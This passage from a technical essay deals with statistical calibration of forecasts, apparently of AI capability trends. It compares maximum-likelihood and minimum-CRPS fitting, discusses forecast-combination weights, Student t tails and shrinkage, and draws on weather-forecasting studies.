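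The most extreme daily temperatures, such as the coldest 5%, were an exception. For these, the linear version with $d$ was usually the best choice however short the record. This is relevant to the ends of a 90% interval, but daily forecasts supply far more cases than AI forecasts do.

### How fitted coefficients narrow the interval

Extra coefficients for the centre cause harm that is more predictable. Like a short training window, they make the training errors smaller than the errors on new outcomes, so an interval based on the training errors is too narrow.

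Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, give the formulas behind this for ordinary regression. Suppose $n$ outcomes scatter around the true line with variance $\sigma^2$, and the forecaster fits $p$ coefficients. On average, each coefficient absorbs as much squared error as one outcome contributes, so the squared training errors add up to $(n-p)\sigma^2$. Maximum likelihood divides that sum by $n$:

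$$\text{average fitted variance} = \frac{n-p}{n}\,\sigma^2.$$

A new outcome at the same inputs has its own noise, with variance $\sigma^2$, and the error in the fitted line adds $p\sigma^2/n$ on average:

$$\text{average squared error on new outcomes} = \frac{n+p}{n}\,\sigma^2.$$

A nominal 90% interval extends 1.645 fitted standard deviations either way. Measured in standard deviations of the actual error, that is only about

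$$1.645\sqrt{\frac{n-p}{n+p}}.$$

The table gives the resulting coverage for twelve outcomes. The third column is calculated as if the fitted variance always equaled its average. In practice the fitted variance varies from sample to sample, and coverage falls more when it is too small than it rises when it is too large. The last column accounts for this, assuming normal errors.

| Coefficients for the centre | $p$ | Coverage at the average fitted variance | Actual coverage |
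|---|---|---|---|
| A constant shift | 1 | 87% | 84% |
| A shift and a slope on the mean of the inputs | 2 | 84% | 81% |
| A shift and four weights | 5 | 71% | 67% |
| A shift and five weights, as in the weather study | 6 | 66% | 62% |

With three outcomes, a shift and a slope would leave a nominal 90% interval with an actual coverage of about 40%.

The figures in the third column depend only on the ratio of $p$ to $n$, so a model with six coefficients needs 36 outcomes to do as well as a model with two coefficients and 12 outcomes. Getting within two percentage points of the stated 90% takes about 18 independent outcomes per coefficient.

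These calculations assume that the true relationship is linear and that the errors are independent and normal, with constant variance. They also assume that new forecasts have the same inputs as the old ones and that the forecaster chose which coefficients to fit before seeing the data. AI forecasts break most of these assumptions, usually in ways that lower coverage further. Correlated errors reduce the effective $n$. Trying several combinations of inputs and keeping the best fit has the same effect as fitting more coefficients than the final model contains.

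New inputs matter too. Rosset and Tibshirani prove that least squares does at least as badly, on average, when the new inputs are fresh draws from the same distribution as the old. If the inputs are normal, the extra squared error is

$$\frac{p\,\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{p+1}{n-p-1}.$$

For twelve outcomes, this lowers the limit on coverage from 84% to 83% with two coefficients, and from 66% to 57% with six. The limit is lower still for AI forecasts, because the horizon keeps growing and each new input tends to lie beyond all the old ones. Fitting a shift and a slope to twelve evenly spaced inputs limits coverage at the next step to about 80%.

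Dividing the squared errors by $n-p$ and using the Student $t$ distribution restores the coverage when the other assumptions hold, but it widens the intervals. The average 90% interval is 16% wider with two fitted coefficients, and 39% wider with six, than it would be if the coefficients were known exactly. Going from two coefficients to six is therefore worthwhile only if the extra inputs reduce the standard deviation of the remaining errors by more than about 16%.

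### Inputs that move together

The weather study shows how nearly duplicate inputs affect the weights. Three of its five forecasts started from data supplied by the same American weather centre, and their correlations in the Hope Airport training window were 0.93 to 0.97. The fit gave these three weights of 0.38, −0.16 and 0.01. Taken literally, the negative weight means that the combined forecast should fall when the second forecast rises and the others stay the same.

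Gneiting and colleagues regard such weights as an artefact, so they set any negative weight to zero, refit the rest, and repeat until none is negative. In the Hope Airport example, removing the input with a weight of −0.16 changed another input's weight from 0.01 to −0.09, so they removed that input too. The final model includes only one of the three similar forecasts, with a weight of 0.31, and the two remaining inputs have weights of 0.31 and 0.25.

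Over the 39 test days, the full and reduced versions had the same CRPS (1.39) and log score (2.33). The reduced version also recalculates $S^2$ from the remaining inputs, and on most test days its estimate of $d$ was above zero where the full version's was almost zero. The near-duplicates had apparently been obscuring the relationship between disagreement and error. Entering two fits to METR's data as separate inputs may obscure it in the same way.

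Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, explain where negative weights come from. For two unbiased forecasts whose errors have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the best weight on the first, when the two weights add up to 1, is

$$w = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

When two forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.95, each forecast should get half the weight if they are equally accurate. If the first has errors 5% larger, its weight drops to 2%, and if they are 10% larger, to −38%. Twelve outcomes are too few to detect differences that small. The standard error of the fitted weight would be about 0.9, so an estimate of 1.2 or −0.3 would not be surprising even if the forecasts were equally accurate.

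The harm this does depends on whether the inputs stay close together. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, show that when the errors in the weight are independent of the forecasts, estimating it adds

$$\operatorname{Var}(w)\,\operatorname{Var}(X_1 - X_2)$$

to the variance of the combined forecast. Similar inputs make the first factor large and the second small. With twelve outcomes the product is about 8% of the error variance, roughly what any single coefficient costs. But if a benchmark trend and a capability index have moved together for three years and then come to differ by a full doubling, an error of 0.9 in the weight shifts the forecast by 0.9 doublings. A new task suite could separate them like this overnight.

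Radchenko and colleagues point out that a negative weight can help when all the inputs err on the same side, because it lets the combined forecast fall outside their range. The inputs to AI forecasts may well err together, since they share so much data. Radchenko and colleagues also show that zero is an arbitrary cutoff for the weights. With a cutoff chosen to suit the data, their combinations of forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey beat equal weights by more than 10% for inflation and more than 20% for unemployment. But the cutoff is one more number to estimate, and if all the inputs have been running low, the constant $a$ can correct that with a single, far more stable parameter.

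### Equal or fitted weights

The evidence on whether to fit weights at all seems to conflict. In the weather study, forcing the five weights to be equal made the scores up to 7% worse. But *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews half a century of work in which simple averages have repeatedly matched or beaten more elaborate schemes. Researchers call this the forecast combination puzzle, because the best weights should by definition do at least as well as equal ones.

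Much of the answer is that estimating the weights adds error. Claeskens and colleagues simulated a series a million times, each time using 30 observations to estimate the weights for combining two forecasts of the next value. When the two forecasts were about equally accurate, the estimated optimal weights gave a squared error 3 to 4% larger than equal weights did, close to the $1/30$ expected from fitting a single coefficient. When one forecast had more than twice the error variance of the other, the estimated weights gave a squared error about 15% smaller than equal weights did.

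The simulation included a simpler rule that ignores the correlation and weights each forecast by the inverse of its error variance. This rule was never more than about 1% worse than equal weights, and at best it was 14% better. Wang and colleagues report the same pattern in real data, where combinations that ignored correlations did better than those that estimated them. They also cite studies in which regression weights restricted to be non-negative did at least as well as the simple average and better than other regression weights.

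Large records favour fitted weights. In the M4 forecasting competition, which had 100,000 series, the runner-up learned its weights from the characteristics of the whole collection. Even there, an equally weighted combination came third on the yearly series. A changing system favours equal weights. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) notes that structural breaks are another suspected reason why estimated weights perform erratically. AI forecasters have a short record and a trend that may have broken at least once.

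Error from estimating the weights may not be the whole explanation. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that uncertainty in the underlying forecasts is so much larger than the effect of the weights that two sets of weights must differ surprisingly widely before their results differ measurably. Under the two-forecast formula, if two equally accurate forecasts have a correlation of 0.95, putting all the weight on one of them raises the error variance by less than 3% compared with averaging them. A dozen outcomes are too few to detect that difference, so a comparison of weighting schemes on past AI forecasts will mostly reflect luck.

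The number of outcomes reconciles the weather result with the puzzle. With equal weights, the weather model has two coefficients for the centre, and with five separate weights it has six. At $n = 12$, the four extra coefficients raise the typical error by about 13%, almost twice the 7% improvement from separate weights in the weather study. If the improvement stayed at 7%, separate weights would start to reduce the overall error at about 26 independent outcomes, or more if the inputs keep moving beyond their earlier range.

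With only a dozen outcomes, then, an AI forecaster should usually drop near-duplicate inputs, average the rest on a logarithmic scale and leave $d$ at zero. An input with a clearly worse record can get less weight by the inverse-variance rule. That leaves the constant shift $a$ and the variance $c$ to fit. Correcting a bias removes its square from the expected squared error, but estimating the shift from $n$ outcomes adds $\sigma^2/n$. For errors with a standard deviation of 0.84 doublings, the spread of Cotra's forecast, the correction helps on average only if the true bias exceeds 0.24 doublings, or about 18%.

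## Why maximum-likelihood fits go wrong

A dozen past outcomes is enough data to fit a shift and a constant variance. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit them, can get the spread wrong in either direction. A single bad miss makes the intervals too wide, while a short record that happens to contain none usually makes them too narrow.

### How one miss widens every interval

In an invented example, ten past forecasts had errors of −1.2, −0.8, −0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.3 and 5 doublings, and the forecaster knows that the method has no bias. The first nine errors are ordinary, and the tenth is a miss by a factor of 32.

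For a normal distribution with a known mean of zero, maximum likelihood sets the variance equal to the average squared error. The ten squared errors add up to 30.33, and the miss accounts for 25 of that. The fitted standard deviation is therefore 1.74 doublings, compared with 0.77 without the miss.

Choosing the spread that gives the lowest average CRPS leads to a different answer. For an error $y$ and a forecast centred on zero, differentiating the closed form of the CRPS with respect to $\sigma$ gives

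$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CRPS}}{\partial\sigma} = 2\varphi\!\left(\tfrac{y}{\sigma}\right) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\left(\sqrt{2}\,e^{-y^2/2\sigma^2} - 1\right).$$

At the minimum this derivative averages zero over the record, so

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-y_i^2/2\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.707.$$

Each error adds between 0 and 1 to the sum, with a value near 1 if the error is much smaller than $\sigma$ and near 0 if it is much larger. With ten errors, the sum has to reach 7.07, which happens when $\sigma$ is about 1.04. At that value, the nine ordinary errors supply nearly all of the sum and the miss adds about 0.00001. Without the miss, the fitted $\sigma$ would be about 0.84.

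The next table changes only the tenth error.

| Tenth error, in doublings | Maximum likelihood | Minimum CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 1.74 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 3.25 | 1.04 |

The difference comes from how the two scores treat a distant outcome. The log score contains half the squared standardised error, $y^2/2\sigma^2$, so widening the forecast reduces the penalty more for larger errors. Far from the centre, the CRPS is close to $|y| - \sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, so widening the forecast lowers it by about the same amount however large the error is. Raising the standard deviation from 1.04 to 1.74 cuts the squared term for the error of 5 from 11.6 to 4.1, but lowers the CRPS only from 4.4 to 4.0.

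Minimum CRPS can withstand two enormous errors in ten, but not three. No error can contribute more than 1 to the sum, so if three of the ten are enormous, the other seven cannot reach 7.07 by themselves. The fitted spread then has to grow until those three contribute too.

The two fits give 90% intervals of ±2.9 and ±1.7 doublings, or factors of 7.3 and 3.3 either way. Both intervals contain nine of the ten errors, so coverage at 90% is no reason to prefer either fit. At 60%, the likelihood interval still contains nine errors, while the CRPS interval contains the six expected of a calibrated interval.

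A miss also moves the centre if the forecaster fits a shift. The maximum-likelihood shift is the average error, which is 0.55 doublings with the miss and 0.06 without it. Minimising CRPS sets the centre so that the PIT values average one half. A PIT value cannot exceed 1, so the miss raises the shift only to about 0.24.

The forecaster should do the CRPS fit in doublings, because forecasts of the longest horizons would dominate the average score if horizons were measured in hours. A maximum-likelihood fit gives the same answer on either scale, provided the forecaster converts the distribution along with the data.

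### Telling a fluke from a trend break

Whether the narrower or the wider fit is better depends on what caused the miss. If METR had published a wrong figure and later corrected it, the forecaster should correct the record and refit. If the miss came from an unusually lucky measurement, it should stay in the record, because such luck will also affect future published figures. If the growth rate has changed lastingly, the forecaster should fit a new trend rather than widen the interval around the old one.

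The warning sign of a change in growth is usually a run of moderate misses in the same direction rather than one huge error. If the doubling time fell from 196 to 131 days, a forecaster who kept using the old rate would be about 0.9 doublings too low on every one-year forecast. Five independent, unbiased forecasts in a row all miss in the same direction about 6% of the time. But one-year forecasts issued every quarter are not independent, because each overlaps the next by nine months. A single jump can push four of them off together, even if growth then returns to its old rate.

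Later outcomes and other benchmarks help to distinguish between a lucky measurement, a single jump in capability, and a change in the growth rate. After a lucky measurement or a single jump, growth continues at the old rate, but if the growth rate has changed, outcomes keep moving further from the old trend. A similar jump on benchmarks that share no tasks with METR's suite would suggest that the models themselves changed, while a jump confined to one suite would suggest that the measurement was the cause.

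Even a forecaster who has explained the miss and updated the trend should allow for another one. One miss in ten forecasts is weak evidence of how often misses occur, since the exact 95% confidence interval for their frequency runs from 0.3% to 45%. Suppose the forecaster assumes that one forecast in ten will go badly wrong, with errors that have a standard deviation of 5 doublings, and that errors in the rest have a standard deviation of 0.77. This mixture has a 90% interval of ±1.7 doublings and a 98% interval of ±6.4. The normal curve fitted by CRPS has the same 90% interval, but its 98% interval is only ±2.4. The likelihood fit's 90% interval is too wide at ±2.9, and its 98% interval is too narrow at ±4.1.

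### The 2005 weather comparison

Gneiting and colleagues compared the two fits on real forecasts, using the 39 test days and 40-day training window from the rest of their study. They reported results for the central two-thirds interval, which should contain 66.7% of outcomes.

| Forecast and fitting method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, maximum likelihood | 72.7% | 5.92 degrees |
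| Temperature, minimum CRPS | 68.6% | 5.43 degrees |
| Pressure, maximum likelihood | 68.1% | 4.92 millibars |
| Pressure, minimum CRPS | 65.9% | 4.71 millibars |

For temperature, the likelihood intervals were 9% wider, and their coverage was six percentage points above the target. For pressure, the difference was small, and both fits came within 1.5 points of the target. From these results and earlier work on density forecasts, the team concluded as a rule of thumb that maximum likelihood tends to make intervals too wide.

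The two fits had nearly the same average scores. For temperature, the CRPS on the test days was 1.615 with the likelihood fit and 1.606 with the CRPS fit, and the log scores were 2.490 and 2.487. The fit that minimised the CRPS in training did slightly better even on the log score. But the test covered only 39 days of one spring in one region, so differences this small could easily reverse in another season.

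Gneiting and colleagues preferred the CRPS because a few extreme cases can dominate the log score. For example, the intervals of the uncorrected temperature ensemble were far too narrow. Correction lowered its CRPS from 2.07 to 1.61 and its log score from 21.45 to 2.49.

The choice of score also affects which mistakes look worse. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) proves that, for a normal forecast with the right centre, the log score penalises halving the true variance more than doubling it, while the CRPS does the reverse. If the true standard deviation is 1, doubling the variance worsens the expected log score by 0.10 and the expected CRPS by 0.020. Halving the variance worsens them by 0.15 and 0.014.

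Buchweitz and colleagues found the same tendency in forecasts of Covid-19 deaths and of retail sales. Forecasters who issued relatively wide distributions generally ranked at least as high on the log score as on the CRPS. Choosing a fitting method for AI forecasts by its CRPS therefore favours narrow intervals, and choosing it by the log score favours wide ones. The true distribution still scores best on average under both, so this preference matters only when every candidate is somewhat wrong, which is normal with a dozen outcomes.

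### When the assumed tails are too thin

The 2005 comparison covered only the middle two-thirds of the distribution, so it could not show what minimum CRPS does to the tails. Gebetsberger and colleagues examined the whole distribution, using 581,076 pairs of temperature forecasts and observations from 11 stations in central Europe between 2011 and 2016. They fitted a separate model for each station and lead time, 311 in all, and tested each on held-out data.

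Gebetsberger and colleagues found that neither the maximum-likelihood fit nor the CRPS fit was well calibrated with a normal distribution. At their Alpine site, for some lead times, the likelihood fit's 90% intervals contained too many outcomes and the CRPS fit's contained too few. The CRPS fit was sharper and did better near the centre, but more outcomes fell in the extremes of its forecasts. They concluded that a gap between the two fits is a sign that the assumed distribution is wrong, and that neither fitting method is better in general.

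Replacing the normal distribution with the heavier-tailed Student $t$ nearly closed the gap and improved the forecasts. Among the models fitted by likelihood, the $t$ had a better log score than the normal in 97% of cases and a better CRPS in 86%. For forecasts 18 hours ahead, however, the fitted $t$ put too much probability in the tails, and a logistic distribution, whose tails lie between those of the normal and a heavy-tailed $t$, was better calibrated.

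A simulation confirmed that assuming the wrong distribution was the cause. The team generated 5,000 forecasts with outcomes from a logistic distribution, fitted distributions by maximum likelihood and by minimizing the CRPS, and repeated this 1,000 times. When they wrongly assumed a normal distribution, the likelihood fit gave a larger spread than the CRPS fit. Both fits remained miscalibrated in single runs with up to 50,000 forecasts. Both methods recovered the true parameters when the team assumed a logistic distribution, and the likelihood estimates varied slightly less between repetitions.

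The table shows the trade-off for a heavy-tailed case. It gives the actual coverage of a normal curve fitted by each method to unlimited data from a $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom. This distribution has about the heaviest tails that Gebetsberger and colleagues estimated at any station and lead time.

| Stated probability | Maximum likelihood | Minimum CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 76% | 63% |
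| 90% | 93% | 87% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% |

The likelihood fit's central intervals are much too wide, and its 99% interval is slightly too narrow. The minimum-CRPS fit's central intervals are nearly right, but outcomes fall outside its 99% interval five times as often as they should. The CRPS fit is therefore better for estimating the most likely range, while the likelihood fit is better for preparing for extreme outcomes. More data would not help either fit, because no normal curve matches the shape of the distribution of outcomes.

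*Minimum CRPS vs. maximum likelihood*, a short summary of work by Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018), describes the CRPS fit as somewhat more robust when the assumed tails are wrong and the likelihood fit as slightly more efficient when they are right. For a normal distribution with a known centre, the minimum-CRPS condition implies that, in large samples, minimum CRPS needs about 24% more outcomes to estimate the spread as precisely as maximum likelihood. With a dozen outcomes, the standard error of the fitted standard deviation is roughly 20% for maximum likelihood and 23% for minimum CRPS. This loss of precision is worth accepting if bad misses are a serious possibility.

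Under the same theory, the two fitted standard deviations typically differ by about 11% when ten errors come from a normal distribution. In the ten-error example, the likelihood fit is 68% wider, far more than chance would explain. Without the miss, the likelihood fit is 8% narrower, which is unremarkable. Computing both fits takes little extra work, so an AI forecaster can use the comparison as a routine check. But a small gap in a short record doesn't show that the tails are thin, because the record may not contain a bad miss yet.

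### Why short records usually give narrow intervals

Fits to short records often err the other way, producing intervals that are too narrow. Siegert, Sansom and Williams (2015), in *Parameter uncertainty in forecast recalibration*, corrected a Canadian climate model's forecasts of annual temperature, training each correction on the previous 25 years. They fitted a shift, a slope and a constant spread, then issued a normal distribution as though those three numbers were exact. The 90% intervals contained only 81% of outcomes. When they allowed for uncertainty in the three numbers, coverage rose to 89%.

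The two results differ because the weather team had much more data for each fit, with about 22,000 temperature readings in its 40-day window for eight parameters. Even if shared weather had made each day's readings count as only one observation, fitting the six coefficients for the centre would have lowered the coverage of a two-thirds interval to about 59%, but the likelihood fits covered 68% and 73%. The wrong shape of the distribution more than offset any narrowing from fitting the coefficients.

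A record of a dozen AI outcomes has both problems. Even with normal errors, fitting a single shift lowers the coverage of a nominal 90% interval to about 84%. Heavy tails can increase the fitted spread, but only if the record happens to include a bad miss.

Suppose twelve errors come from the same $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled so that its true standard deviation is 1.73 doublings, and the forecaster knows the centre. About 71% of such records contain no error above 4 doublings in either direction. In those records, maximum likelihood typically gives a standard deviation of about 1.25, and its nominal 90% interval covers about 87%. In the other 29%, the estimated standard deviation is typically 1.9 or more, and the interval covers about 95%. The interval is therefore too narrow most of the time and too wide when the record contains a large error. Fitting a shift as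 well would lower the coverage in both cases.

The two faults work in opposite directions, so they can cancel, and an interval may have roughly the right width by luck. This is unlikely to last, because the narrowing from fitted coefficients fades as the record grows, while the error from a wrong shape remains. An AI forecaster should therefore not take good coverage on the first dozen outcomes as evidence that a normal distribution fits.

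Fitting by minimum CRPS also produces intervals that are too narrow. It uses the same training errors, which are too small by the same factor, and it gives less weight to a miss, the one outcome that might have widened the interval. Switching from likelihood to CRPS helps after a miss that the forecaster has good reason to regard as a fluke, but it changes little in a short record without a miss.

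The log score can expose the problem because it penalises narrow forecasts heavily. Siegert and colleagues tried many training windows on 8,879 daily temperature forecasts for a point near New York. When they ignored parameter uncertainty, the log score was best with a 400-day window, while the CRPS was best with a 60-day window. When they allowed for the uncertainty, both scores were best with 50 days. The long window had apparently kept the intervals from being too narrow, but it also made the forecasts adapt more slowly. A forecaster who uses the log score to choose a training window for AI trends could likewise get a better spread but an outdated growth rate, without noticing.

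### Variances that collapse to zero

Other failures come from the search for the best parameters. The search is safe when the only parameters are a shift and a constant spread, because the likelihood solution is a simple formula and the average CRPS, being convex in the centre and standard deviation, has a single minimum. It can fail when the model has additional variance parameters.

The most common failure is estimating a parameter as exactly zero. The parameter that matters most for AI is the rate at which the trend itself changes. Stock and Watson's *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model* studies a model in which observed growth is the current trend growth plus noise, and trend growth moves by a small random step each period. When the steps are small, maximum likelihood often estimates their variance as zero, even though the trend is changing.

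In one of their settings, a standard likelihood estimate of drift was exactly zero 65% of the time. Over twelve half-years, with the noise from the earlier invented series of five growth rates (about 0.45 doublings per half-year), the same setting would let trend growth drift by about 0.65 doublings per half-year. Growth that began at 1.4 doublings per half-year could easily end near 0.75 or 2.05, and the estimated drift would still usually be zero. This translation is rough because the 65% comes from simulated series of 500 observations. A zero estimate also removes all allowance for future changes in trend growth from the forecast interval.

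How often this happens depends on how the growth rate at the start of the record is treated. In the same setting, a version of maximum likelihood that averages over possible starting values gave zero only 35% of the time. Shephard and Harvey (1990), in *On the Probability of Estimating a Deterministic Component*, had already found this dependence when the trend truly is constant. In that case, maximum likelihood gives zero 96% of the time without the averaging and 66% with it.

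Stock and Watson applied the model to American economic output per person from 1947 to 1995. The standard likelihood estimate of the drift in trend growth was zero, which implied constant trend growth of 1.8% a year. Yet average growth was 2.75% in the 1950s and 0.62% in the early 1990s. They also computed estimates designed to fall above and below the true value equally often, and the largest of these implied that trend growth had slowed by 0.9 percentage points. Their confidence intervals included no change, so nearly 50 years of quarterly data could not show whether trend growth had changed. A few years of AI data will not be enough to detect such changes either, so the forecaster should treat a fitted value of zero as a lack of information about them.

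### Several optima and starting values

Gneiting and colleagues warn that their fitting routine may not find the best solution and that the answer can depend on where the search starts. One reason is that they kept the disagreement parameter $d$ from becoming negative by writing it as $d = \delta^2$ and searching over $\delta$. By the chain rule, the slope of the score with respect to $\delta$ is $2\delta$ times its slope with respect to $d$, so the slope with respect to $\delta$ is zero at $\delta = 0$ whatever the data. A search that starts at zero stays there, and one that comes close moves away slowly. Their near-zero estimates of $d$ for pressure probably reflect a weak relationship in the data, but a stalled search could also have produced them.

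The likelihood of a heavy-tailed distribution can have several peaks, and a trend break can easily produce them. Suppose six early forecasts had errors of zero and the four latest had errors of 3 doublings. A forecaster fits a shift using a $t$ distribution with one degree of freedom and a scale of 0.5 doublings. The likelihood then has one peak at a shift of about 0.05 and another at about 2.9. The first is higher because it fits six errors closely and leaves only four as outliers. But if the trend has changed, the lower peak is the right one for the next forecast. The likelihood does not depend on the order of the errors, so no optimiser can determine which peak to use, and the forecaster has to look at the dates.

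Estimating how heavy the tails are can also make a fit unreliable. In *Robust Regression with Student's T*, Ng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 outcomes from a very heavy-tailed distribution and tried to estimate its degrees of freedom along with the other coefficients. The optimisation failed in 3.4% of runs with 40 regression coefficients and in 66.8% with 60. Fitting a shift and four weights to twelve AI outcomes gives about the same ratio of coefficients to data as the 40-coefficient case. Ng and colleagues also found that the optimisation could report success and still return an unreliable value, because the likelihood was nearly flat or numerically unstable around its peak.

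Forecasters can check whether these problems affect the forecast by running the fit from several starting points and comparing the forecasts as well as the parameters. If the fits score almost equally well but their 90% intervals differ widely, the data have not determined the interval, and the model has too many parameters for the available data.

### A better fit that forecasts worse

Finding the true optimum can make matters worse. *Comments on “Calibrated Surface Temperature Forecasts from the Canadian Ensemble Prediction System”* (Hamill, 2006) criticised a study that combined 16 weather forecasts by placing a normal curve around each one and adding the curves with separate weights. The study fitted the weights and the width of the curves by maximum likelihood on 25 to 80 days of data. Most forecasts received a weight of zero, and the few with nonzero weights changed from one day to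 the next.

Hamill tested whether such weights could be right using 14 forecasts from a single weather model. The forecasts were statistically interchangeable, so the correct weights were equal. They predicted temperatures about 1.5 kilometres above Montreal four days ahead. For each of 8,355 days, Hamill fitted 14 weights and one spread to the previous 40 days.

The fitting routine started from equal weights and increased the likelihood step by step until the gains fell below a chosen tolerance. With a loose tolerance, it stopped while the weights were still fairly similar, but a strict tolerance let it continue until they were very unequal. The extra steps improved the fit to the training data, as the method guarantees, but worsened the fit to new data.

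Hamill measured skill as the improvement in CRPS over long-run frequencies, where 1 would be a perfect forecast. With a short training window, fitted weights scored 0.35 and equal weights scored 0.38. With 22 years of training data, both scored 0.41 because the fitted weights were nearly equal. The fitted weights had done worse because of the short window, rather than the likelihood method itself.

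Stopping the search early helped only because it started at equal weights, which were the right answer. Fixing the weights as equal gets the same benefit more reliably.

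## Fitting the spread when data are few

A forecaster who uses equal weights has fixed them in advance, and can fix parameters of the spread the same way. With a little more data, the forecaster can use the record to adjust the fixed value, or widen the interval to allow for what the record leaves uncertain. The forecaster can also draw on errors from other series, and with enough past errors no longer has to assume a shape for the distribution.

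### Fixing parameters in advance

Fixing a parameter needs no data, but it assumes that the chosen value is closer to the truth than an estimate would be. Farmer and Lafond first estimated $\theta$, the share of one year's shock that a technology repeats in the next, separately for each of their 53 technologies. Eight estimates were $+1$ or $-1$, the ends of the allowed range, and the rest ran from $-0.41$ to $0.91$. Because errors in the separate estimates would have done more harm, they used one value for every technology, accepting that it would be wrong for many. Lafond and colleagues cite earlier hindcasts on similar data in which fitting more than one parameter to a short series often made the forecasts worse.

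A forecaster can also set the standard deviation by judgement instead of estimating it from the data. If the chosen value is 20% too low, a nominal 90% interval covers 81% of outcomes. Estimating the standard deviation from five growth rates and treating the result as exact gives about 82%, even if everything else in the method is right. So a judgement within 20% of the truth is about as good as a fit to five growth rates. However, a fixed value doesn't improve with more data as a fitted one does, so the forecaster has to keep comparing it with new errors.

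### Shrinking weights towards equality

Shrinkage is a compromise between a fixed value and a fitted one. For two forecasts whose weights add up to 1, let $\hat w$ be the fitted weight on the first and $s$ its standard error. If the forecaster expects the best weight to lie around one half with a standard deviation of $\tau$, the shrunken weight is

$$w = \tfrac12 + k\left(\hat w - \tfrac12\right), \qquad k = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}.$$

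When two equally accurate forecasts have errors with a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of the fitted weight is about 0.9 after twelve outcomes. With $\tau = 0.2$, $k$ is about 0.05, and a fitted weight of 1.2 shrinks to 0.53. The data would count as much as the prior expectation only after about 240 outcomes, so a forecaster with twelve outcomes loses almost nothing by using equal weights.

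According to *A Bayesian Framework for Combining Valuation Estimates* (2007), Clemen and Winkler proposed this approach in 1986 for any number of forecasts. Diebold and Shin (2019) get a similar effect by adding to the fit a penalty that grows as the weights become less equal. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) contrasts this penalty with one that pulls the weights towards zero. The latter would make forecasts of a growing time horizon fall behind.

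Someone also has to choose how strongly to shrink. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) sets the mix of fitted and equal weights from the forecasts' past errors and the differences between them. With a dozen outcomes, that mix is one more number estimated from the same short record, so setting it by judgement is probably safer.

Shrinkage is more useful for the constant shift that corrects a bias. Suppose twelve errors have a standard deviation of 0.84 doublings, and the forecaster expects biases of around 0.25 doublings in either direction. The formula, with zero in place of one half, gives $k \approx 0.5$. If past forecasts were half a doubling too low on average, the forecaster would raise the next one by a quarter of a doubling. This avoids an all-or-nothing decision about whether the bias is real. Shrinkage fails if the prior expectation is badly wrong, for example if a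 new task suite makes one input far worse than the others.

### Student t tails

A heavy-tailed distribution limits how much one bad miss can widen the interval. The forecaster replaces the normal curve with a Student $t$ distribution, fixes its degrees of freedom $\nu$, and fits only the scale, because fitting $\nu$ as well takes far more data. Gebetsberger and colleagues used an average of nearly 1,900 weather forecasts for each of their 311 fits. Their maximum-likelihood estimates of $\nu$ had a median near 9, and half fell between about 6 and 14. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of heavy tails in technology costs, so there is no strong reason to set $\nu$ much lower for AI than these weather estimates.

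For example, take the ten invented errors from the comparison of fitting methods, nine ordinary ones and a miss of 5 doublings. Maximum likelihood with $\nu = 4$ gives a 90% interval of ±2.0 doublings, compared with ±2.9 for the normal curve. A larger miss could widen the $\nu = 4$ interval to at most about ±2.2.

The choice of $\nu$ matters most at the extremes. For the same standard deviation, a $t$ distribution with $\nu = 4$ degrees of freedom has a 90% interval 8% narrower than a normal distribution's and a 99% interval 26% wider. A forecaster who publishes only 90% intervals therefore gains little from heavy tails unless the record contains a miss. The $t$ distribution is also symmetric, but an acceleration in AI progress would put all the large errors on one side.

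### Plugging in a variance or averaging over it

The Student $t$ distribution appears when the errors are normal but the forecaster doesn't know their variance, as in the random-walk formula. The five growth rates in the earlier series had a standard deviation of 0.453 doublings. With so few observations, the 90% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.29 to 1.07 doublings.

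A forecaster who plugs in the fitted value issues a single normal curve with a standard deviation based on 0.453. Averaging means drawing a normal curve for each plausible value, weighting each curve by how plausible its value is given the data, and adding them up:

$$f(y) = \int N(y;\,\mu,\sigma^2)\;p(\mu,\sigma^2 \mid \text{data})\;d\mu\,d\sigma^2.$$

The wide curves in the average put probability far from the centre, and the narrow ones cannot remove it. With the usual assumption of no prior information, the average is exactly a $t$ distribution.

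For a correction with a shift $\hat a$ and a slope $\hat b$, Siegert and colleagues give the full result. Let $m^*$ be the new input forecast, $\bar m$ the mean of the $n$ past inputs, $Q$ the sum of the squared distances of those inputs from $\bar m$, and $\hat c$ the fitted standard deviation of the errors. The outcome $y^*$ then satisfies

$$\frac{y^* - (\hat a + \hat b m^*)}{\hat c\,\sqrt{1 + 1/n + (m^*-\bar m)^2/Q}} \;\sim\; t_{n-2}.$$

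The 1 under the square root represents the new outcome's noise, $1/n$ the uncertainty in the overall level, and the last term the uncertainty in the slope. The last term grows as the new input moves away from the old ones, as it usually does for AI. With twelve evenly spaced inputs, the 90% interval is 29% wider than the plug-in interval at the next step and 44% wider four steps ahead. If the forecaster fits only a shift by maximum likelihood, averaging makes the interval 19% wider and raises its coverage from 84% to the stated 90%.

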